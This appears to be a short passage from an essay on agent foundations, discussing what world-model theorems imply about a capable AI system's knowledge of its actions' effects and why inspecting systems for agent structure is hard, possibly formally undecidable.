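The world-model theorems already imply that a system that is good at enough goals contains accurate information about the effects of its actions. A regulator could therefore infer that the system has some of the knowledge it would need to cause harm, but not that it is inclined to cause harm.

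Inspection is difficult whichever answer is right. Dovetail's *Defining agents* suggests that detecting an agent would probably involve finding where the system represents its world model and its values. Researchers can do part of this for small game-playing networks, but not yet for the largest language models. Altair lists "agent structure is formally undecidable" among the theorems that might be true. If it is true, no single procedure could correctly determine whether every possible system has agent structure, though researchers could still settle the question for particular systems, especially those designed to be easy to inspect.
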